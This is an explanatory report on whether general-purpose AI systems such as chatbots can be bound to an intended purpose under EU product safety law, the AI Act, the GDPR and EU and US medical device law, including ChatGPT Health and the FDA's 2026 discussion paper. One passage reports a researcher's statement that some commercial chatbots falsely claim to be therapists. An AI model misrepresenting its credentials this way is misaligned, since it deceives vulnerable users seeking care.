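# Whether general-purpose AI can be held to an intended purpose

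## What an intended purpose is, and why general-purpose AI strains it

A product's intended purpose is the use for which its maker offers it. European product safety law judges products by this purpose. A kettle must boil water safely, but it need not be safe for every conceivable use. In 2024 the European Union (EU) included the idea in its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The idea suits a system with a single task, such as reading X-rays or ranking job applicants, but it suits a chatbot less well. The same chatbot can draft a lease, explain a rash and correct a student's Portuguese, and its maker cannot know in advance which of these a given customer will want. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a stated purpose can still bind anyone in that situation.

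### What a product's purpose decides

Most consumer goods other than food come under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. The consolidated text at EUR-Lex (2026) defines a product as safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with its use. A product's safety therefore always depends on its use. A kitchen knife can cut fingers and still count as safe, because its purpose is to cut. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) even uses knives as the example of a product that doesn't need safety instructions, since buyers know the danger.

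A product's intended purpose can decide which law applies to it. The European Commission's Blue Guide (2022), a handbook on EU product rules, explains that when two laws could cover the same product, analysing its intended purpose sometimes settles the choice. Ordinary electrical equipment falls under the rules on low-voltage devices, while electrical equipment for medical purposes falls under medical device law. Two identical lamps can therefore fall under different laws if a company sells one to light a desk and the other to treat a skin disease.

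The maker must then complete a risk analysis before the product goes on sale. According to the Commission's guidelines, the maker considers the product's design and composition, its effect on other products, and the people likely to use it, especially children, older people and people with disabilities. Appearance also matters, because a detergent decorated with cartoon characters will attract children whatever is written on the label. The maker records the analysis and any supporting test reports in a technical file and keeps it for ten years. If the product meets the relevant European standards, authorities presume that it is safe with respect to the risks those standards cover. The maker then explains the intended use to the buyer in the instructions. When national authorities inspect the product, they check it against the purpose the maker defined and the reasonably foreseeable conditions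 of use.

Intended purpose also affects who is responsible for harm. The Blue Guide gives the example of a professional machine tool meant for trained workers under an employer's supervision. If a rental firm hands the tool to untrained consumers, the Commission does not hold the manufacturer responsible. A change of purpose can also restart the whole process, because a modified product can count as new. According to *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), a summary of the guide by the law firm Cooley, this happens when three conditions are met: the modification changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard has changed or the risk has grown; and someone makes the product available.

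Makers therefore have a motive to describe their products narrowly, but two things limit what they gain by it. The Blue Guide defines intended use as the use described in the manufacturer's information "or the ordinary use as determined by the design and construction of the product". Makers must also allow for foreseeable uses beyond those they describe.

### A step stool

Suppose a company sells a folding two-step stool for reaching kitchen shelves, with a rated load of 150 kilograms on the label. If a woman who weighs 80 kilograms sets it on a level floor and steps up to fetch a pan, that is intended use. If her son sits on it to tie his shoes, the instructions do not mention that use, but nobody would call it misuse. CEN and CENELEC, which write many of Europe's technical standards, call such cases "other expected use" in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in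 standards* (2021).

Then the family paints the ceiling. The father folds the stool, leans it against the wall and climbs it like a ladder. He weighs 110 kilograms and carries 50 kilograms of plaster, which together exceed the rated load by 10 kilograms. The instructions forbid both uses, but the maker could have predicted them. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the maker's information but that one can anticipate from common knowledge of the product and from lawful, predictable human behaviour. The standards bodies advise makers to look for such misuse in accident records and in experience with similar products. A maker who has done so might make the stool stronger than its rated load requires, fit feet that grip at an angle, and print a warning where a climber will see it.

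Throwing the stool through a shop window, or propping up a car with it and crawling underneath, falls into a last category, which CEN and CENELEC call "other misuse" or abuse. This category covers uses that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate and uses that the user knows to be unlawful. Manufacturers and writers of standards do not need to plan for abuse, except in a few fields such as security.

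The lines between these categories are less firm than the example suggests. EU laws use at least five different phrases for foreseeable use. The two bodies call this confusing, and they leave each standards committee to decide, within the applicable law, whether its standard should deal with foreseeable misuse. The Commission's own handbook excuses the maker of the rented machine tool, but a footnote in the same passage warns that non-professionals may end up using tools made for professionals, and that design and instructions must allow for this. The scheme still works for a stool because a stool can be used in few ways, and after some years of accident reports its maker knows nearly all the ways people fall off it.

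### The definitions in the AI Act

The AI Act places the duty to state a purpose on the provider: whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for private, non-professional activity, is a deployer. These terms come from the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, and four more from the same article carry most of the argument about general-purpose AI:

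- The intended purpose (point 12) is the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider specifies it in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse (point 13) is use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.
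- A general-purpose AI model (point 63) is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider markets it, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Models still in research, development or prototyping before market release fall outside the definition.
- A general-purpose AI system (point 66) is a system that rests on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, both directly and as a part of other AI systems.

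The trained network behind a chatbot is a general-purpose AI model, and the chatbot itself is a general-purpose AI system.

The first two definitions differ from the older product rules. Under point 12, an AI system's intended purpose is what the provider has written or stated about it, whereas the Blue Guide also recognises an "ordinary use" determined by a product's design. Point 13 omits the word "lawful", so a predictable crime can count as foreseeable misuse of an AI system, whereas under the older rules a predictable crime involving a product such as a stool would count only as abuse.

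Several other terms in Article 3 depend on the intended purpose. The "performance" of an AI system is its ability to achieve that purpose. "Testing in real-world conditions" means testing the system for that purpose. A later change that alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed is a "substantial modification". Whether a system is high-risk, and so subject to strict duties under the Act, also depends partly on its intended purpose. For the uses in Annex III, those duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) counted this heavy reliance on intended purpose among the draft Act's shortcomings.

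By contrast, the AI Act's final definitions of general-purpose models and systems depend on what they can do, not on what the provider intends. The version that the EU's member states adopted in 2022, reproduced in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider *intended* to perform generally applicable functions such as translation or image recognition. The Act therefore contains both rules that depend on purpose and capability-based rules, which apply because of what a system can do, whatever its provider says it is for.

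### Where an open-ended system breaks the chain

A system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays shows how the purpose-based rules are meant to work. The provider states that the system is for adult patients and hospital scanners, with a radiologist reading the result. From that statement, the provider can list what might go wrong, such as a missed infection, a false alarm, or a clinic trying the system on children. It can test for each problem and set a pass mark, because confirmed diagnoses show whether the system's answers are correct.

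The provider of a chatbot has trouble at the first step, because an honest description such as "an assistant for work, study and everyday questions" lacks the specific context and conditions that point 12 calls for. A risk assessment based on that description has to cover the dangers of nearly everything people do with words. And if performance means the ability to achieve the intended purpose, a system without a particular purpose has no particular performance to measure. Providers can test many tasks one by one. Uuk and colleagues considered using lists such as BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models that contained 213 tasks, and O\*NET, a database of occupations that contained about 19,500, but noted that such lists overlap and go out of date. An inspector also learns little from a good score on listed tasks about a task that nobody thought to include.

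Misuse is a departure from the intended purpose, so when the purpose is as wide as "everyday questions", hardly any use counts as misuse. The provider can narrow the purpose through a usage policy, the contractual list of what customers may and may not do, but much ordinary behaviour then becomes highly foreseeable misuse. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in this way to reduce their exposure to the Act, though whether such exclusions work is a separate dispute.

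Uuk and colleagues go further and argue that some systems cannot be confined to a task at all. One reason they give is adaptability. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right prompts let them use the game for everything else GPT-3 could do. Another reason is emergence, which means that new abilities appear as developers train larger models on more data. After training, neither the developer nor the users may know all that a model can do, and a developer cannot foresee the misuse of an ability it has not discovered. The argument from emergence is stronger, because AI Dungeon gave its players an open text box and so doesn't show how well a more determined designer could have confined the model to the game.

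Product law does have ways to deal with objects of many uses, such as rope, knives and personal computers. Where the stated use is vague, it relies on foreseeable use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do the same for chatbots, treating them as consumer products under the General Product Safety Regulation. That regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products, including risks to mental health, so a product's foreseen use should not cause depression or poor sleep. A provider cannot avoid that duty by describing its chatbot as a writing aid. When a company builds a narrower product on a general model, such as a tool for sorting job applications, that product also has an intended purpose, even if the model inside it has none. Intended purpose is therefore hardest to apply where people use the general system directly. The comparison with a knife also fails there, because a knife, unlike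 a general AI system, has few dangers, and they are familiar and stay the same from year to year.

### Purpose limitation, a rule about data

EU law has a second tradition of binding things to purposes, which developed in data protection, largely independently of product safety. The principle of purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing the data further in ways incompatible with those purposes.

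The rule allows some reuse of data. An organisation that wants to put its data to a new use can ask the people concerned for consent or rely on exemptions for public archives, research and statistics (Biega, 2023, *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*). If it can do neither, it can assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five things to weigh: any link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

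Suppose a company keeps recordings from a voice-operated speaker and wants to use them to train software that predicts illness from speech. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, mention this kind of reuse as one with real benefits. The reuse looks doubtful on the five criteria. Playing music on request has little to do with diagnosis, customers spoke to the device at home without a patient's expectations, health predictions are among the most sensitive data, and a wrong or leaked prediction could do harm. Pseudonymisation would reduce the harm from a leak. None of the criteria has a fixed weight, so a company lawyer and a regulator could weigh them to reach opposite conclusions.

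Whether a new use counts as a change of purpose also depends on how the organisation worded the original purpose. In Biega's test case, a film service adds a new genre and uses customers' old ratings to recommend films in it. This changes the purpose if the stated purpose was "recommendations of dramas and comedies", but not if it was simply "recommendations". A chatbot's vaguely worded purpose covers new uses in the same way.

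Biega and Finck quote Moerel and Prins, two Dutch legal scholars who argued in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned" because of big data. Biega and Finck reply that data-driven systems could work with much less personal data than they use, since the gains from adding more tend to shrink. This answers the objection that such systems need unlimited data, but does less to answer the objection that they need to reuse data, which is the one that concerns purpose. Biega and Finck attribute the principle's problems partly to thin guidance and weak enforcement, and partly to the cost of removing personal data from a trained model. The removal problem has since led to proposals for applying purpose limitation to the trained model itself.

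Biega reports that in August 2023 a public tracker of GDPR penalties listed only one case that cited Article 6(4), and the organisation in that case had not carried out the assessment at all. The figure probably understates enforcement, since an authority can punish reuse under Article 5 without citing Article 6(4). Even so, it gives little sign that regulators challenge the assessments that organisations make.

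Product law governs products, and under the Blue Guide the decisive moment is when a product first goes on the market. Purpose limitation governs personal data by binding whoever holds the data, each time someone wants to use it for something new. A company can therefore sell a safe chatbot that it trained on data collected for another purpose.

### Function creep

Function creep is the gradual extension of a system or its data beyond the uses it was introduced for. Critics of surveillance often use the phrase, but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first full analysis of it. Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of law and technology, notes that systems acquire new uses all the time and that people usually call this innovation, so those who call it "creep" must be objecting to more than growth. In the article's opening, reprinted by The Living Library, he says the word suggests slowness,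 invisibility, stealth and something uncanny.

His definition is "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change must be one of kind, but people must mistake it for more of the same. Innovation can be just as transformative, but according to a longer abstract in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, part of the concern with function creep is that people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as transformative and in need of discussion. To call something function creep is thus to demand a debate that should already have taken place.

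A public library, for instance, records loans so that it can get its books back. Later it uses the records to recommend titles, and later still it lets the police search them for readers of certain books. That last use turns a lending record into a tool for investigation. It is function creep in Koops's sense if the library introduces it unnoticed in a software update. The term fits badly if the city council votes for police access after a public hearing, because nobody has overlooked the change, though the objections may be just as strong. This distinction determines whether "creep" is the right criticism of several surveillance systems discussed below, which acquired new uses through legislation.

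The definition also assumes that a system has a "proper activity" from which it can stray. Arif Kornweitz doubts that algorithmic systems have one. In an essay that KIM HfG Karlsruhe's *Function creep* introduces, he argues that builders make these systems multifunctional, so creep is their normal mode of operation rather than a technical exception. His point is hard to dispute for general-purpose AI, but it is weaker for a database that a legislature created for one stated reason.

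A system can also get worse without changing its purpose. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes surveillance powers whose aim stays largely the same while the limits on them weaken, often because officials argue that the limits make the powers ineffective. He calls these changes safeguard rollbacks, and someone who watches only for new purposes will miss them.

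### Four senses of being held to a purpose

People who ask whether a system can be held to its purpose may mean any of four things, and this report compares the ten cases that follow on these four.

The maker may state the purpose, as on a stool's label, in a chatbot's usage policy, or in the statute that set up a police database. Such a statement is easy to make and doesn't by itself stop anyone from using the thing differently, but without one, no use would count as a departure from its purpose.

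Users may keep to a product's intended purpose. Most people who buy a step stool use it as intended most of the time, out of habit and because they don't want to fall. Neither reason applies strongly to a chatbot, because asking for something outside its stated use takes no more effort than asking for something within it, and often the user has never read the policy.

A product's design can enforce its purpose. A domed cap on a stool prevents people from standing on the top, even if they haven't read the instructions. Software can enforce its purpose through filters, refusals, access controls and the deletion of data after a set time. These are safeguards, a term that also covers organisational measures such as audits and approval by a second official.

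Finally, an authority may punish departures from the purpose. Product safety authorities can fine businesses and act mainly against them; a man who uses his stool as a ladder faces no penalty. Data protection authorities act against the organisation that holds the data. When a state body, such as a police force or a defence ministry, departs from the purpose, punishment depends on whether another institution has the power to impose it and wants to.

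## Health chatbots under medical device law

Regulators have long decided whether a product is a medical device by what its maker intends it for. In the EU, a company must put the CE marking on a medical device before selling it, to declare that the device conforms to EU rules. In Britain, the company needs clinical evidence that the device performs as intended. Neither requirement applies to a product that does not count as a medical device, even if doctors use it every day. This approach has been harder to apply to software than to scalpels or pacemakers, because one program may both record a patient's weight and calculate a drug dose from it.

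### Two European judgments

The first case concerned ActiveTwo, a machine that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), a law firm's note on the case, explains that the Dutch company BioSemi made the machine and that cognitive science researchers used it. BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. A competitor, Brain Products, sued, arguing that the machine was a medical device whatever BioSemi intended and needed certification as one. Two German courts dismissed the claim, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*, but the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, had doubts and referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

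The wording of the law gave Brain Products some support. The EU's Medical Devices Directive of 1993 listed the purposes that make a product a device. Most of them mention disease or injury, but one is the "investigation, replacement or modification of the anatomy or of a physiological process". A machine that records brain signals investigates a physiological process, whether the person wearing the electrodes is a patient or a student volunteer. In *Brain Products* (case C-219/11, 2012) the Court still held that a product that fits the wording falls outside the directive if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose.

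Five years later, a manufacturer wanted the opposite result. A French decree had made certification compulsory for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France, which sold such software, asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree. They argued that at least some of these programs were medical devices that already carried the CE marking, so France could not require a second certificate. The French court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether such software was a medical device, and the Court answered in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem* (C-329/16).

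The Court set two conditions, one about the software's objective and one about its action. On the objective, it repeated from *Brain Products* that the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be "specifically medical", and that use in a medical context is not enough. It also relied on a recital the EU legislature added in 2007, under which general-purpose software does not become a device through use in a healthcare setting. For example, a spreadsheet does not become a device when a hospital uses it to plan night shifts. On the action, the Court held that software need not act directly on the body.

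The Court then distinguished programs by what they do. A program has a medical purpose if it checks the drugs a doctor is considering against the patient's data and warns of interactions or excessive doses. A program that only stores or transmits data, or that repeats the contraindications from a drug's instructions, does not. The Court cited European Commission guidelines that also exclude software working as a digital library, which finds information without modifying or interpreting it.

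In *Snitem*, the judges inferred the program's intended medical purpose largely from what it did with patient data. That inference is safe for single-purpose software such as a drug-interaction checker, because engineers have to build that function deliberately. It is much less safe for a language model, which may be able to check interactions simply because its training text included pharmacology.

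The Court also held that where software consists of several modules, only the medical ones need the CE marking, and the manufacturer must identify where each module begins and ends. A manufacturer can do this for a hospital system with separate billing and dosing modules, but not for a chatbot that answers billing and dosing questions in the same window, because the chatbot has no such boundaries.

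### Blank wristbands

The Court returned to the relation between intention and function in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), decided on 2 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that a German distributor had sold a nursing service blank plastic wristbands on which staff could print a patient's name. The manufacturer's brochure cited statistics on medical errors and promised help in giving the right drug to the right patient. A German fair-competition association argued that this made the wristbands medical devices. The Court disagreed because a device needs both a medical purpose indicated by the manufacturer and an objective ability to perform a medical function, and the blank wristbands had neither.

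Law firms quickly applied the ruling to AI. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* advises companies to assess each product feature separately. An AI note-taking tool that transcribes a consultation may count as administrative, but one that ranks possible diagnoses or suggests a dose is more likely to be a device. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* warns that a company can't avoid the rules by calling a product administrative if it objectively supports diagnosis or treatment decisions.

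That warning goes somewhat further than the wristband case required. The Court held that the maker's medical claims could not turn a plastic wristband into a medical device. A chatbot company is in the reverse position, because its product has medical ability but carries a disclaimer. The test has two necessary conditions, so medical ability alone does not make a product a device. Another part of the judgment supports Bird & Bird's reading. According to Osborne Clarke, the Court also held that the manufacturer's statements must be read from the recipient's point of view and cannot settle the intended purpose by themselves. A court could use that passage to disregard a disclaimer that no ordinary buyer would take seriously, though the Court of Justice has not yet decided such a case.

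### The American rule

US law also depends on intention, but it admits more kinds of evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which the governing statute defines partly as articles "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under section 801.4 of the FDA's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the phrase refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show that intent. So can people's use of the product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose that appears in neither its labels nor its advertising.

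Companies have fought over that last point for years. In 2015 the FDA proposed to drop the clauses about knowledge. When it later kept a version of them, drug and biotechnology groups petitioned for a delay, according to *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA issued the present text in August 2021. The accompanying explanation in the Federal Register, *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”*, rejects the argument that only promotional claims count. It quotes four Supreme Court justices who observed in 2000 that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". Those four were dissenting, and the majority left the question open, so the quotation carries little legal weight. The FDA's better support is a 1976 congressional report, which accepted that officials may consider how people use a product when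 deciding whether it is a device.

The 2021 text gives companies one protection. The FDA will not treat a firm as intending an unapproved use *solely* because the firm knows that health care providers use its device that way. Suppose a company sells an authorised laser for removing tattoos and learns that dermatologists also treat scars with it. This knowledge alone does not change the laser's intended use. But if the company also trains its sales staff to recommend settings for scars, the FDA can consider both the knowledge and the training as evidence of intended use. The lawyer Minsk (2021) makes this point in advice to companies.

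This protection covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review, and only their use by health care providers, so a company cannot rely on it for a consumer chatbot that has no authorisation and is used by patients at home. Even so, knowledge alone does not necessarily make a chatbot a device, because section 801.4 provides only that such knowledge *may* show intent, and leaves the FDA and the courts to decide how much weight to give it.

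Chatbots also complicate the question of what a manufacturer knows. The maker of a step stool learns of only some misuse, months later, through accident reports, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every question its users type. Section 801.4 does not define knowledge, so it is unclear whether a company "knows" what is in logs that nobody has read.

An intended use can also change after the first sale. A distributor or seller that intends a product for different uses than its supplier did must provide labelling for the new uses. A start-up that sells a general chatbot to clinics for sorting urgent cases therefore has its own duties, whatever the model's developer intended.

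### Chatbots with and without medical claims

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. The agency said that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and does not claim that it can be used medically. It is likely to be one if someone develops or adapts it for specifically medical purposes, or if its developer claims that it can be used medically. The MHRA conceded that developers of medical chatbots might struggle to meet the rules, partly because they may lack documentation for a model that another company trained, but said that this did not exempt them.

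Later the same month the MHRA published *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), guidance for companies whose software is a medical device. These companies must state what their product does, whom it should benefit, who should use it and where, with "a high level of clarity and specificity". Taken with the earlier document, this means the regulator requires precision only from companies that have already acknowledged a medical purpose. Describing a chatbot as "an assistant for everyday questions" helps to keep it outside the device rules, even though the same description would be far too vague as a purpose statement for a medical device.

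OpenAI tested the boundary of medical device law in January 2026 by launching ChatGPT Health. Users can upload their health records, and the company promises to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. It also says the product is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, McCarty (9 January 2026) noted that generative AI had so far largely escaped FDA oversight.

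On 6 January, three days before McCarty's article, the FDA issued two new guidance documents on health software. Both interpret exclusions that Congress wrote into the device definition in 2016. The first exclusion, for clinical decision support, covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and that the software does not analyse medical images or signals (Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, 2026). The second covers software for a healthy lifestyle that is "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of disease (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, 2026).

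In the wellness document, the FDA moved closer to relying on the maker's stated purpose. In 2025 it had treated products that estimate blood pressure as inherently medical. Now a wristband that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if its maker's claims concern only wellness and it meets the other conditions. The FDA still limits the product's messages to users. They may suggest that a professional's evaluation could help when a reading is out of range, but they may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A chatbot asked about the same reading could easily do all three in one reply.

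Danzis and Dworkin point out that neither document directly addresses consumer medical chatbots. Neither exclusion fits these chatbots well, because a patient who asks what a blood test means is not a health professional, and the question usually concerns disease. But a product that fits no exclusion is a device only if it meets the legal definition, which depends on its intended use.

### What people use them for

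The evidence of actual use is clearest for mental health. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, Carnegie Mellon AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The figure covers only people who already use language models, so the share of the whole population is smaller, and it excludes questions about rashes, drugs or test results. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, by the research institute Data & Society, draws on the institute's own studies to argue that language models regularly function as mental health tools, and that this complicates the usual notion of intended use.

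Agnew also told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Rules based on a maker's claims are poorly suited to this. The MHRA's statement covers claims by the developer, and section 801.4 covers statements by the people responsible for labelling and their representatives. A sentence that a model generates in a private conversation is neither an advertisement nor, in any ordinary sense, a statement by an employee. A regulator could treat it as evidence of the product's design, especially if the company knew about it and did nothing.

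### The argument that they are already devices

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA needs no new law to act on ChatGPT Health. They cite the rule that one medical function can bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only promote a healthy lifestyle. They also rely on the broad American view of intended use, which treats a disclaimer as one piece of evidence among several. OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask its original chatbot about health, and consumers will predictably use the health version to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI has built no barrier against this use, the lack of one is part of the product's design and therefore evidence of what OpenAI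 intends.

The legal part of this argument is sound as far as it goes, since section 801.4 admits design and known use as evidence. The factual part is weaker. Martin and Peile ask readers to take the predicted use for granted, and they observe that OpenAI's advertisements mention no safeguards against misuse. But a product can have safeguards that its advertisements don't mention, and showing that it has none would require testing how it responds when users ask for a diagnosis. They also cite findings that chatbots gave misleading medical advice nearly half the time, but error rates bear on whether the FDA *should* regulate a product, not on what its maker intended.

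The best reply is that if a product had to be regulated whenever it can help with diagnosis and its maker knows people use it that way, the FDA would also have to regulate search engines and home medical encyclopaedias. Search companies know that people type in their symptoms, and publishers sell the encyclopaedias to readers who want to work out what is wrong with them. Neither product prevents anyone from reaching a diagnosis. The libertarian magazine *Reason* made a related complaint after the November 2025 meeting, warning in *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025) that the FDA's approach threatened to bring many useful wellness chatbots under the agency's oversight.

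Martin and Peile have a partial answer. They write that a health chatbot, unlike the health website WebMD, tailors its output to the records a user has uploaded. *Snitem* rests on much the same distinction, although it has no force in the United States. A program that checks one patient's prescriptions is a device, but a digital library that retrieves a page about drug interactions is not. This distinction leaves textbooks and ordinary search outside the rules. ChatGPT Health has a weaker claim to be excluded, because its main attraction is that it works with the user's own data.

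The line is harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot. A woman who asks what ibuprofen does is asking for general information. If she adds that she is 71, takes a blood thinner and has a sore knee, the next answer may be advice about her in particular, even though no setting has changed and the company has made no new claim. A regulator who classified the whole chatbot by the second answer would be regulating a general product by its capability, but classifying it by the first would ignore the advice. OpenAI made the problem a little easier for regulators by launching a separate health product, whose own name, features and marketing give them something narrower to assess.

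### The FDA's request for comment

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. One risk it named was uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This uncertainty arises partly because many such devices run on general-purpose models, which people can adapt to health tasks the developers did not originally intend, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes.

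The FDA proposed to assess risk along two axes. The first is the software's autonomy, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user toward an action, to acting without a human. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Explaining what cholesterol is would rank low on both, while telling a man with chest pain to wait until morning would rank fairly high on autonomy and high on harm. The FDA added that functions for patients may carry more risk than functions for professionals, since patients may not recognise a mistake. In its view, adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, accepted that point but asked for clear criteria for what counts as directive.

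Both axes concern what a system does, so the scheme replaces intended purpose with function, but only for products that are already devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA left open whether any given function is a device. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency adds that it is not addressing whether its existing legal powers would cover the approaches it discusses. The Chamber wants the FDA to first decide whether each function is a device, and not to treat the use of generative AI as decisive.

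A second proposal bears more directly on whether a general system needs a narrow purpose. The FDA suggested testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. Testers would first use benchmarks to assess a device's clinical knowledge, reasoning, safety and communication, then check its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. A medical licence does not list every question a doctor may answer, so a similar test of competence could suit a system whose uses nobody can list in advance. The Chamber objected that a claim of general "competency" implies more than tests can show. It prefers testing each device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. That would give inspectors firmer results, but it would again require a list of tasks.

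The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would help reveal uses that the maker had not planned for, but it would not cover general chatbots outside the device rules, which have the least defined purposes.

Companies have already adapted to the limits of FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. By the time of that report, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none using generative AI, and it did not oversee commercial chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants closer oversight of chatbots whether or not companies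 market them for health.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that the agency plans to develop a policy, but Covington expects formal rules could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

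## General-purpose AI systems under the AI Act's high-risk rules

Under medical device law, a company that describes its chatbot vaguely has a fair chance of avoiding the rules. The AI Act's drafters started from the same idea of intended purpose, and had to decide how to treat a vague description of a chatbot that could be used for hiring, grading exams or granting welfare benefits. They changed their position several times between 2021 and 2024, and the European Commission reopened the question in 2026.

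### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risks, and had no provisions on general-purpose systems (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A system was high-risk if its intended purpose was on a list of sensitive uses, or if it was a safety component of certain regulated products. A company selling a text generator that was not intended for any listed use would therefore have had no high-risk duties. Anyone who changed the purpose of a high-risk system would have become its new provider, but this rule did not cover a customer who gave a low-risk system a high-risk purpose.

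The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, filled the gap in November 2021 with a compromise text that favoured the makers of general systems. Placing such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. Whoever gave it a regulated purpose would become the provider and take on the duties, though that company usually knew least about how the system had been trained.

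A year later, in December 2022, the Council largely reversed its position. It agreed to extend the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, once the Commission had adapted those requirements. A provider could avoid them by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider who learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps against it. The exemption was hard to rely on, because a company with millions of users always has some reason to expect that a few will ignore the instructions.

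Legal scholars criticised this text for different reasons. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), objected that providers would have to manage the risks of every imaginable high-risk use, which they considered close to impossible and affordable only for the largest companies. They wanted most duties to fall on concrete high-risk applications. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos, in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), argued that sorting generative systems by intended purpose makes little sense because their makers don't know the context in which people will use them. They suggested a separate category for general-purpose systems, with a duty to monitor and reduce the risks that arise from their enormous scale. Boine and Rolnick, who had criticised the draft's reliance on intended purpose, compared the exercise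 to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

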